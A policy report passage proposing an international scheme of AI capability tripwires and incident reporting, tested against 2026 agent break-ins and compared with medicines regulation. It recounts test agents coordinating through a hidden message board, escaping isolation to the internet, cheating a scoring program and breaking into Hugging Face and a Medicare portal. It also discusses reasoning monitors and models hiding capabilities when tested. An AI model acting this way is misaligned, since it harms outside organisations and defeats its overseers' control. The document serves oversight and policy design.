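If a tripwire were set at 40 hours, a normal working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below it under the standard method and above it under the other two. Whoever writes the scoring rule would therefore decide whether the developer has to act. METR considered none of the figures robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors and had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement.

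The right rule for counting these attempts depends on the harm governments fear. Counting a stolen answer as a failure makes sense if they fear that AI will take over long research projects, because the model hasn't shown that it can do the work. If they fear cyberattacks, breaking through the test's defences is evidence of the ability they are worried about. Throwing out the attempts is the worst choice for a tripwire, because it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. A rule could also require testers to report the result under each way of counting and send the case to a panel whenever the results fall on different sides of the threshold.

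Company thresholds have similar ambiguities. One sign of OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is AI progress five times as fast as in 2024, "sustainably for several months". A model could be well over that threshold for months before anyone could confirm it. OpenAI therefore added a sign that may appear earlier, an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, but somebody still has to decide what counts as outperforming them.

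### Choosing the response

A false alarm can be disruptive. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that even work unrelated to security could be affected. People who see many false alarms may also start to ignore alarms. A missed crossing may be far worse, but only if the dangerous model would have done harm that the response would have prevented.

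The comparison can be written as a simple rule. Let *q* be the probability that the model really has the capability, *L* the damage that the response would prevent on average if it does, and *C* the cost of the response. Acting is worthwhile when:

q × L > C

Suppose the feared attack would cause $10 billion in damage and the response would lower its probability by 20 percentage points, so *L* is $2 billion. A $500 million pause is worthwhile only if *q* is above 25%. Better security that prevents as much damage for $20 million is worthwhile once *q* is above 1%. These figures are invented, and real ones would be very uncertain, but a tripwire should have more than one step because cheap responses can begin on much weaker evidence than a pause.

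| Response | What it achieves | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the national authority and the body | Other governments and defenders can prepare | The model remains just as dangerous |
| Restrict access | Fewer people can misuse the model, while trusted defenders can still use it | It does nothing about theft or harm during internal use |
| Secure the weights (the model's parameters) | Thieves find it harder to get a copy without safeguards | Authorised users and the model itself can still do harm |
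| Pause training, internal use or release | Developers and officials gain time to test and repair safeguards | The existing model still needs protection, and developers elsewhere may continue |

The most useful of these responses depends on the harm feared. If outsiders might misuse a model, the developer should first restrict access. If the model might act against instructions, restricting customers' access does nothing about internal use, so the developer has to isolate and monitor the model or stop running it. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. That is a considerable expense for a large developer, but less than the cost of a pause.

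The other protections depend partly on security, because anyone who steals a model's parameters can remove its refusals. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do the same, so it has to be tested before publication. Karnofsky suggests a tripwire that bars only publication of the parameters, but he points out that open models have large benefits and that some risks may justify better security without justifying a ban on publication.

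Restriction is sometimes the wrong response. Karnofsky notes that if law-abiding campaigns could not use an extremely persuasive model, those willing to break the rules would have an advantage. Governments might do better to allow wide use. Crossing a persuasion tripwire could therefore simply start an urgent review.

### A draft tripwire for cyberattacks

The draft below puts these choices together. It covers one capability and assumes a body like the Venice one.

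| Part | Draft text |
|---|---|
| Harm feared | A cyberattack that disables essential services or causes more than $10 billion in damage |
| Capability | From a single instruction, the model takes control of a defended company network it has not seen before, with no further human help |
| Models covered | Every registered frontier model, including those in internal use |
| Test | 60 attempts, three on each of 20 secret networks that national institutes maintain. Testers use a version that does not refuse, with the best available tools and a fixed time limit |
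| When to test | At agreed points in training, before internal use, before release and every three months afterwards |
| Early-warning score | 4 to 6 successes |
| Crossing score | 7 or more successes, or any escape from the test environment |
| Response to early warning | Within 7 days the developer strengthens security and begins monthly tests. It may not publish the parameters |
| Response to crossing | Within 24 hours the developer notifies the national authority, halts training and release, and confines the model to an isolated environment. Within 72 hours the authority tells the body the level reached |
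| Who may lift it | The national authority, after independent experts approve a safety case and two reviewers from other member states confirm the test results |
| Deadline for a decision | 30 days after the developer submits the safety case. If the authority has not decided, the restrictions stay |
| Review | Institutes replace a quarter of the networks every six months, and states review the scores once a year |

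With these scores, a model with a true success rate of 5% has about a one-in-three chance of triggering at least an early warning. This is acceptable because the response to an early warning imposes a fairly small burden. The same model would trigger a halt only 3% of the time. A model with a true rate of 20% would fall below the crossing score 3% of the time, but would fall below both scores only about once in a thousand tests.

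Any successful route through a network counts, including one that the test's designers didn't foresee. This prevents a repeat of METR's dispute over cheating. If the model finds an answer file or alters the scoring program, the testers record that separately, repair the test and repeat the attempt. If the model escapes the test environment, that alone triggers the tripwire.

Example-3, the invented model from the register, took over 13 of 20 simulated networks in its developer's test. The 95% interval for its success rate is about 41% to 85%, so it is very likely well above the threshold. The official testers would need about 11 attempts to see seven successes, and could stop there because further failures would not change the result. They would have to test the model before 2 March 2027, when internal use was due to start. The developer would then keep the model isolated and prepare a safety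 case. If it submitted the case on 1 May, the authority would have until 31 May to decide, and a June release would still be possible.

To support the case, testers could try 299 times to get a complete attack from the finished product. If every attempt failed, they could be 95% confident that attempts of that kind succeed less than 1% of the time. More inventive attackers might do better, so the developer would also have to monitor accounts after release. While the authority considered the case, it could let selected defenders use the model in the isolated environment to find and fix flaws in their own software.

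The 20 networks are probably the weakest part of the draft. Real companies have staff who notice an intruder and respond, and a simulation without them would overstate the danger. A network built in 2027 will also become easier to attack as methods spread, so a score of 7 may mean something different two years later. Institutes would have to share the networks to get comparable results, but each copy gives a developer another chance to obtain them and train its model on them. The American and Chinese institutes would have to trust each other with the same secret test. If they refused, each could build its own set and let the other test an older model on it once, which would at least show whether the two sets were about equally hard.

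## Testing the scheme on the agent break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators have published accounts of the break-in, which makes it a good case for checking what registration, disclosure and tripwires would have achieved. Three weeks earlier, another OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website. That case shows what happens when the harm occurs outside the developer's country.

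### The break-in at Hugging Face

The first signs came in May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI was training several research models in environments meant to keep agents off the internet and, in most cases, apart from each other. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in a shared internal service, and on 26 May an agent reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both behaviours in late May. In early July the agents' activity took down the shared service. Security staff repaired it and testing resumed, but the leaders of that response did not know that agents had been using the service as a message board.

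The attack came mainly from a model that OpenAI calls Internal Model 1 and never meant to release. OpenAI was testing how well this and other models could attack software when they lacked the safeguards in its customers' versions. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these 198 tasks rebuilt the message board and began to look for answers outside OpenAI.

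METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents used the board. According to Greenblatt (2026), who summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the agents worked out a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. Mission Local reports that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of the company's data-processing machines and downloaded four private code repositories. The attack did not raise their scores, because OpenAI's scoring program lacked the check they were trying to get past.

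Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and told the police. It knew that AI agents were responsible but not which model they ran on (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July. OpenAI connected the alarm to the attack the next day, after it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026). OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

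Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-ins soon afterwards. Anthropic's dated back to April and affected three organisations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

### Eighty-three days to tell Australia

In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending on 19 June, Australian time. It failed to get non-public data from one agency, then retrieved non-public files from the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. This account comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and texts. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

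OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August while reviewing old test runs, and emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable* gives the delay as 84 days, but the correct figure is 83, because the article counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. OpenAI took 53 days to discover the breach and another 30 to tell Australia. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted more facts first and now thought it better to give notice with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

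The government then took nine more days, until 19 September, to tell the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. OpenAI had written to a mailbox for security tips from the public, where staff found the email about 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and rated the incident "low" in impact.

### What each measure would have caught

A duty to register at release would never have applied to Internal Model 1. If registration had been required before training, the model would probably have been on an American authority's list by the end of June, assuming it passed the compute threshold. The entry wouldn't have prevented the attack, but it could have helped on 16 July, when Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. With an emergency contact at every frontier developer, the authority could have asked them all to check their own systems that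 day. OpenAI's agents were still breaking into its internal network until 19 July, so a check might have stopped them up to three days sooner. If the attacker had been someone running an open-weight model, the developers' checks would have found nothing.

Routine disclosure would have come too late. If summaries of internal use were due 30 days after the end of each quarter, as in New York, the one for April to June would have arrived on 30 July. Reports on finished products would also have helped little. OpenAI later found that models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. An official who read about the customer version could therefore have badly underestimated the risk from the same model in a laboratory. Evaluators inside the company might have learned about the internet access in May,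 but only if the team that noticed it had told them.

The draft cyber tripwire treats any escape from the test environment as a crossing. The internet access on 26 May would have counted as one, 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI would have had 24 hours to notify the authority, halt training and isolate the model. Of registration, disclosure and the tripwire, only the tripwire had a good chance of preventing the attack.

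The scheme would have worked only if someone recognised the escape. OpenAI has monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI has since improved the monitors with this incident in mind.

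The halt would also have had to cover every model in the faulty environment, since the others could have used the same weakness if only one had been stopped. The Medicare agent may not have escaped at all, because its task involved research on public websites. The tripwire would therefore also need to trigger when an agent enters someone else's system without permission.

Speed is another problem. The agents did much of their work at Hugging Face within 13 hours, according to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. A report due within 24 hours can warn the next victim, but stopping an attack in progress requires a faster response, like OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alarms.

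A tripwire based on a cyber score would also require more tests of the kind that went wrong here, which are run on models without their refusals. The proposed body should therefore set a standard for isolating test environments before it requires the tests.

### Deadlines that start with discovery

Incident reporting fits these cases better than any other part of the Venice package, though the signatories left it unclear whether states must adopt it. Under disclosure, officials receive facts about a model on a schedule, whereas an incident report is due when something goes wrong.

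California already had such a duty, but a state official said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. California, New York and Illinois define reportable incidents by the same four categories. Three require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. That higher risk is hard to show when nobody was hurt and the financial loss was small.

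Arnold and Llerena object that officials often need the report to judge whether the condition is met. They would require reports of unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in dangerous fields and security failures, even if no harm has occurred. The state's emergency office replied that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. This concern is fair because too many trivial reports would make the serious ones easy to miss, but requiring reports only when an agent breaks into another organisation would be narrow enough to avoid that.

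The table shows when first reports would have been due if each rule had applied. The European deadline is the one the EU's Code of Practice sets for serious cybersecurity breaches.

| Rule | Time allowed after discovery | Hugging Face (traced 20 July) | Medicare (found 11 August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours | 23 July | 14 August |
| EU Code of Practice | 5 days | 25 July | 16 August |
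| California | 15 days | 4 August | 26 August |
| What OpenAI did | | Told the public on 21 July | Told Australia on 10 September |

OpenAI would have met every deadline for the Hugging Face incident but missed them all for the Medicare incident. Under all three rules, though, the deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident, so somebody has to decide whose knowledge counts. For the escape that preceded the attack, that could have been late May, when one team noticed the internet access, or July, when senior staff understood what it meant. An international rule should count what any employee knows, because otherwise companies could gain time by keeping their managers uninformed.

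A reporting deadline counted from discovery also gives companies a reason not to look for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it searched its records. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day on such searches and had told over 100 organisations about incidents. A company that had deleted its records would have had nothing to report. Developers should therefore have a duty to monitor their agents and keep the logs for a fixed period.

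Arnold and Llerena think the full report on many incidents, including the one at Hugging Face, could wait while the company repairs the damage, with a simple notice first if necessary. The Medicare case suggests the notice should be compulsory. A developer could send two sentences within 24 hours and the explanation weeks later. The EU's Code works similarly, with updates at least every four weeks until the incident is over and a final report within 60 days after that.

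Australia has started to write its own rule. A government review of the Medicare breach made 18 recommendations, one of which was that agencies consider compulsory, time-bound reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. The government accepted all of them and on 10 November announced plans for an AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* notes that the full review remains unpublished. The review also suggested a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement did not address limits on how officials may use what a company reports. Without such limits, a company at risk of prosecution would have reason to report as little as possible.

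### Which state to tell

None of these deadlines would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. A developer reports to the authority in California, New York or Brussels, which may or may not pass the report on. California's officials may forward reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and state agencies, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, but foreign governments aren't on the list. The EU can share confidential information with countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September would not have reached Australia either.

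States closed a similar gap after the nuclear accident at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident nearly three days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident was in force by October. It requires a state to notify affected states "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, of any accident on its territory that may send radioactive material across a border in amounts that could matter for another state's safety. The notifying state gives the time, place and nature of the accident and adds details as it learns them. The IAEA passes the information on, and every state names a contact point.

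Three features would carry over well to AI. The duty begins when a release is likely, so an AI version could cover an escape before anyone is hurt. The first message can be incomplete. There is also a named contact point, which would have kept OpenAI's email from sitting in a public mailbox for 36 hours.

The convention has weaknesses that an AI agreement should avoid. It requires notification "forthwith" but sets no deadline in hours and no penalty for failing to notify, and reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. It also places the duty on governments, whereas in the Medicare case a company had the information. An AI agreement would need to start by having the developer tell its national authority and the organisation its agent entered. Because an agent can reach a server in any country, the authority should then tell the proposed body even when it does not yet know which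 states are affected.

The affected state may also prefer to keep a breach quiet. The security chief at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without mutual agreement. He may have had good reasons, since the agency was still repairing the portal, but a warning could have helped other governments with similar websites. The body should be able to send such a warning without naming the victim.

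### Plans for the hours after an incident

The other addition in the Venice package is a contingency plan that settles in advance who may shut a system down, who calls whom, what evidence to keep and how defenders get help.

Hugging Face ran into a problem that such a plan could solve. Its staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the attack, and they first tried commercial frontier models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines instead. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face special access for defenders, but a plan could approve national response teams for such access before an attack.

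*Keep Australians safe*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists the country's general crisis framework among its preparations for AI incidents. Yet on 19 September, a representative of the responsible minister was still asking whether anyone had told the AI Safety Institute, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The proposed body could expose such gaps by running regular drills, as the IAEA does to check that its contact points answer.

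### The same events under the scheme

The table assumes that the United States had joined, that the tripwire covered every run in a faulty environment, and that developers had 24 hours to report a break-in to their national authority and the organisation affected. It also assumes that the authority had to tell the body within 72 hours of the discovery. The least certain assumption is that OpenAI's staff would have recognised the internet access in May as an escape.

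| Date in 2026 | What happened | Under the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| May and June | OpenAI began training several research models, including Internal Model 1 | The American authority has a confidential entry and an emergency contact for each model above the threshold |
| Late May | A team noticed that agents had reached the internet; work continued | Within 24 hours OpenAI notifies the authority, halts the runs and isolates the models; within 72 hours the body knows |
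| 19 June | An agent entered the Medicare portal and nobody noticed | The halt prevents this only if it covers the agent's model and environment |
| 5–8 July | OpenAI repaired its internal service and resumed testing | Testing resumes only after independent experts approve a safety case |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Probably prevented by the halt in May |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible | If the attack happens anyway, the authority asks every registered developer to check its agents that day |
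| 20–21 July | OpenAI traced the attack to its agents and told the public | Little change, except that the body also warns other states by 23 July |
| 11 August | OpenAI found the Medicare breach in its records | Services Australia hears by 12 August, and the body alerts Australia's contact point by 14 August |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed a public mailbox at Services Australia | Australia has known for about four weeks |
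| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute heard | The contact point has already told both, under the national contingency plan |

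## Getting developers to report honestly: the medicines precedent

OpenAI found the Medicare breach in its own records and decided when to tell Australia. Medicines regulators depend on companies in much the same way, because a drug company usually designs, pays for and runs the trials of its own product. Since the 1960s, regulators, legislators and journal editors have tried various ways to get companies to report bad results as well as good ones, and researchers have measured how well several of these methods worked.

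### Approval and the trials behind it

In most countries a company may not sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it. In the United States the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The company tests the drug on animals and then on people, in phases. Phase I trials test for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers. Phase II and III trials test whether the drug is safe and works in patients, with Phase III the largest. The company then submits a dossier of all the evidence to the regulator, which approves or refuses the drug and can demand further trials after approval.

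Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation, meaning compulsory testing combined with a veto that depends on the results. The veto gives the regulator control over the tests, since a company that ignores the testing rules won't get its product approved. Companies also make more money from new drugs than old ones, so even a very profitable company needs the regulator's goodwill for its next drug.

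Regulators need a lot of money and access to get developers to report honestly. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), the FDA had a budget of around $8 billion in 2023, about half of it from mandatory company fees. The FDA agrees the test plan with the developer beforehand and can inspect a drug company's data and systems at will.

### Why companies began to register trials

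The American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000 after Congress required companies to register trials of drugs for serious or life-threatening conditions. Many ignored the law. According to the US National Cancer Institute's *Number of Clinical Trial Registrations Increases*, the FDA found that the pharmaceutical industry had registered only 66% of the required trials for May to July 2004, compared with 95% for trials funded by the National Institutes of Health.

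In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its journals would not consider a trial for publication unless the sponsor had registered it before enrolling patients. The rule took effect for new trials on 1 July 2005, and trials already under way had until 13 September to register. The committee sets policy for only 12 journals, but ICMJE's *Update on Trials Registration* reports that many others adopted the rule.

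Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, counted the entries before and after the 13 September deadline. Between 20 May and 11 October the total rose by 73%, from 13,153 to 22,714, with a spike in the weeks around the deadline. Companies' entries for trials of treatments more than doubled, from 2,064 to 4,734, while those from universities, foundations and similar bodies rose from 273 to 4,825. Nearly half of the companies' new entries were for trials the law did not require them to register.

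The entries were not always useful. In May, 91% of Merck's drug and vaccine records gave only a phrase such as "investigational drug" instead of identifying the product. By October Merck had corrected almost all of them, but 21% of GlaxoSmithKline's records were still vague. Companies could choose whether to state the main outcome a trial would measure. Pfizer did so in 221 of its 224 new records and Novartis in 8 of 239. Zarin and colleagues concluded that registering a trial is, by itself, a poor sign that a company is following the policy.

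For a register of AI models, this suggests finding someone who supplies something developers want and will ask for a registration number first. The business customers' check described earlier would work this way, but only for models on sale. Cloud companies could ask for the number before hosting a large training run, which would also cover models that a developer keeps for itself. Developers with their own data centres would escape this check, so chip suppliers or electricity companies might have to make it instead. The registry's experience also suggests that officials should make the important fields compulsory and reject vague entries.

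### Bad results that disappeared

Even a complete register of trials wouldn't show doctors the results. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, could measure what was missing from the medical journals because the FDA keeps its own records. A company has to register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in an application, specify in advance how it will collect and analyse the data, and later give FDA statisticians the raw data to check. Turner and colleagues took 74 trials of 12 antidepressants from these records and looked for each one in the journals.

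| FDA's judgement of the trial | Published in line with that judgement | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 3 | 11 | 22 |

In the published articles, 48 of 51 trials (94%) appeared positive, compared with 51% of trials in the FDA's full data. The articles also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full data did. In the 11 misleading articles, the drug had failed on the researchers' original outcome, and the article highlighted a better result. Nine of the 11 didn't mention the original outcome. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies, researchers or journal editors were mainly responsible.

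The FDA had the full results when it approved all 12 drugs, but doctors and patients did not. AI disclosure could end up the same way, with a national authority reading everything while foreign governments and customers depend on the developer's summary. To prevent this, the public report should account for every test on the list that the developer gives the authority in advance. Developers also invent new tests while a model is in training, and they should be free to add these if the report marks them as later additions.

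The problem also occurs with newer drugs. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, a 2018 study, added 31 trials of more recent antidepressants to the original 74. Journals had published 98% of the positive trials and 48% of the others.

### A law with fines that nobody imposed

In 2007 Congress required sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. For a decade people disagreed about which trials the law covered. A detailed rule settled this in 2017 and allowed the FDA to fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each trial with missing results.

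DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked all 4,209 trials that were due under the new rule by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 of them (40.9%), and either on time or late for 2,686 (63.8%). The proportion on time had not improved since July 2018. The US government did worst, with 31.4% of its trials reported on time. Companies did better than universities, and organisations with many registered trials did far better than those with few, probably because they have staff for the job.

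DeVito and colleagues found no sign that regulators had enforced the law. Fines of $10,000 a day for each of the 1,523 trials with no reported results would have come to more than $15 million a day. The FDA sent its first formal notice of non-compliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law.

Companies behaved very differently when they needed FDA approval. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* covers trials supporting the approval of psychiatric and neurological drugs. Before the 2007 law applied, sponsors had posted results on the registry for 10 of 101 such trials. Afterwards they posted results for all 41, 32 of them within 30 days of the approval. The sample is small and leaves out drugs that failed, whose sponsors have less reason to report. Still, the difference between 41% on time and 100% posted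 suggests that companies respond more to a pending approval than to the threat of a fine.

The FDA has less influence over a company once it has approved the company's drug. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, for which companies had promised 85 further studies. Five years later, they had completed 26. An AI authority should therefore ask for the evidence it needs before it lets a developer release a model, and rely on promises of later testing only where there is no alternative.

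Newer audits show how much reporting depends on a legal duty. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found in October 2020 that about nine in ten of the universities' completed trials on the American registry had no results there. Only four of these trials broke US law, which didn't cover the rest. Results on the registry may also differ from those in journals. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) found at least one discrepancy in 74% of the large trials it examined from leading journals. Some discrepancies will be trivial, but finding any of them required two records to compare.

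DeVito and colleagues set up a public website that lists every overdue trial under its sponsor's name. An international body with no power to fine could publish a similar page for late or missing model reports. There are perhaps ten frontier developers to follow, so this would take very little work.

### Stopping rules and repeated tests

Large drug trials have something close to a tripwire. A data monitoring committee of doctors and statisticians who don't work for the company examines the results at intervals during the trial. In many trials, the patients, their doctors and the company don't know who is receiving the drug, so only the committee can see harm building up. It can recommend stopping the trial if the drug is dangerous, or if it works so well that the comparison group should have it too.

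In December 2006 the committee monitoring a trial of torcetrapib, a cholesterol drug, told Pfizer that more patients were dying with the drug than without it. Pfizer stopped the trial and abandoned the drug at once. The decision was Pfizer's, as is usual, because these committees only give advice.

The committee needs to set its rules before the trial starts, because looking at the data repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose a drug has no effect, and a single test at the end of the trial has a 5% chance of wrongly finding one. If the statisticians run the same test five times at equal intervals and stop at the first positive result, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%. Five separate trials would have a 23% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95^5). The figure for five looks is lower because each look includes all the patients from the earlier ones, so the results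 tend to be similar.

Statisticians deal with this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. The table compares the uncorrected test with two standard corrections from the 1970s, one by Stuart Pocock and the other by Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming. The trial stops if the chance of seeing such a strong result from a drug with no effect is below the percentage shown.

| Look | Uncorrected | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
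|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| Second | 5% | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| Third | 5% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Fourth | 5% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Fifth | 5% | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| Overall chance of a false alarm | 14% | 5% | 5% |

Pocock's rule makes it easier to stop a trial early. The O'Brien–Fleming rule allows early stopping only for overwhelming evidence, but its final test is almost as lenient as usual. Both rules are legitimate, but a company that could choose between them after seeing the data would choose whichever produced the result it wanted.

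The draft cyber tripwire in this report has the same problem, because the developer must test each model several times. A model that succeeds 5% of the time, which is tolerable, has a 3% chance of reaching the halt score in any one test. Over five tests, each with fresh attempts, the chance of at least one false halt is again about 14% (1 − 0.97^5).

States could reduce false alarms by requiring a second full test to confirm a crossing. Two false alarms in a row would happen about once in a thousand times. But a dangerous model, which a single test misses 3% of the time, would go unconfirmed about 6% of the time. Committees that monitor clinical trials often accept weaker evidence to stop a trial for harm than to stop it for success, and the same reasoning applies here. The developer should keep the model isolated until the second test is finished, and the states should decide beforehand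 what happens if the two tests disagree.

An AI developer can't be kept ignorant of the results the way a drug company can, because it runs the model and will see what happens. An outside committee could still keep the test networks secret and decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI itself made that judgement about Astra in August 2026. The national authority, not the developer, would have to appoint the committee and act on its advice.

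### Cooperation without a world regulator

Each state or region decides for itself which medicines to approve, and no international body approves them for the whole world. Several arrangements reduce the work and spread the information.

In 1990 regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation. China's regulator joined in 2017. The council's Common Technical Document, a shared format for medicine applications, has five parts: regional paperwork, summaries, manufacturing quality, animal and laboratory studies, and clinical trials. A company can send largely the same file to many regulators, and each makes its own decision.

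A common safety case for AI could work similarly, with a national section followed by shared sections on training, security, test results and monitoring after release. American and Chinese officials could agree on the headings without agreeing on how much risk is acceptable or seeing each other's files. One drawback of the medicines model is that industry helped found the council and still has seats on it. AI companies would want a similar role and would have a strong interest in keeping the required tests cheap.

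Through its prequalification programme, the World Health Organization (WHO) assesses certain medicines and vaccines, inspects the factories and lists the products that meet its standards. UN agencies and international donors use the list when they buy for poorer countries. Manufacturers apply voluntarily because the list gives them access to this market. The proposed body could assess models for governments that have no institute of their own, but it would need skilled staff and access to confidential evidence. The leading AI developers would also have less reason to apply than drug manufacturers do, since they don't depend on sales to donors.

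**Reliance** lets a regulator with few staff use another regulator's assessment and still make its own decision, much as aviation authorities do with one another's aircraft certificates. To do this properly, it needs the full assessment, including the confidential parts. For AI, a government might refuse to share those parts, and it might also be lenient with a company it regards as a national champion. A state that relies on a foreign review should therefore ask for a second opinion from an institute in another country. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that an international system for AI could be built from national approval regimes that recognise one another and restrict trade with countries outside the system.

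**Shared reports of side effects.** Thalidomide, a sedative first sold in West Germany in 1957, caused severe malformations in thousands of babies whose mothers had taken it while pregnant. Doctors in different countries saw a few cases each, and the connection was not widely known until late 1961. In 1968 the WHO started a programme to pool reports of suspected side effects, and a centre in Uppsala, Sweden, now runs its database.

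Analysts look for a side effect that turns up unusually often in the reports for one drug. Suppose the database has 1,000 reports about a new drug and 30 of them (3%) mention liver failure. Of a million reports about other drugs, 5,000 (0.5%) mention it. Liver failure is therefore six times as common among reports for the new drug. This helps investigators decide what to examine, but it doesn't prove that the drug is to blame, because publicity can prompt doctors to report more cases and the patients may have been sicker to begin with.

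The same method would work for AI incidents if every report carried the model's registration number and described the behaviour in standard terms. On its own, the Medicare breach might have looked like a fault in one website, but pooling it with the other incidents that OpenAI later found would have revealed a pattern. Nobody knows exactly how many people have taken a drug, but developers can count how many tasks their agents have run, so analysts could calculate actual incident rates for AI.

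Carpenter and Ezell think common minimum rules matter more for AI than for medicines, because harm from a model can spread widely and developers may move to countries with weak rules. They also worry that complete uniformity would stop countries from learning from one another's experiments. The history of drug regulation gives some reason to hope that countries with weaker rules will strengthen them. Europe long had weaker standards than the United States, but many observers now consider it the stricter of the two. However, lax drug rules mainly endanger a country's own patients, which gives it a reason to improve them. That incentive may be weaker for AI, because most of the harm from a country's lax rules may fall on people elsewhere.

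### Where a model differs from a drug

The idea of an "FDA for AI" became popular in 2023, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recommended it to the US Senate. The Ada Lovelace Institute then interviewed 20 experts and concluded that foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products, are at least as complex as the FDA's riskiest class of medical devices and could do just as much harm. It recommended requiring developers to get regulators' approval before putting these models on the market. Carpenter and Ezell are more doubtful, because a system of approval depends on conditions that medicines meet and frontier models mostly don't.

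| Condition | Medicines | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| The product stays the same | An approved molecule does not change | Developers and customers can retrain a model or give it new tools |
| It has a defined use and a measurable result | A drug treats a named disease, and a trial can measure survival or recovery | The same model writes software, answers medical questions and runs agents |
| The likely harms are known | Researchers have decades of data on liver and heart damage | The worst harms have not happened, so nobody can estimate how often they would |
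| Regulators can see the tests | Hospitals, ethics boards and registries know about a trial | A developer can test a model in private |
| An unapproved product does little harm | A failed drug stays on the shelf | Someone can steal a model, and an agent can cause damage during a test |

The problem in the third row is probably the hardest to overcome. A trial with thousands of patients gives a fair estimate of how often a drug damages the liver. No such data exist for catastrophes caused by AI, and testers mostly try the scenarios they can think of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that regulators applied to the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac before 2008, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. Unlike a drug, a model may also recognise a test and hide what it can do.

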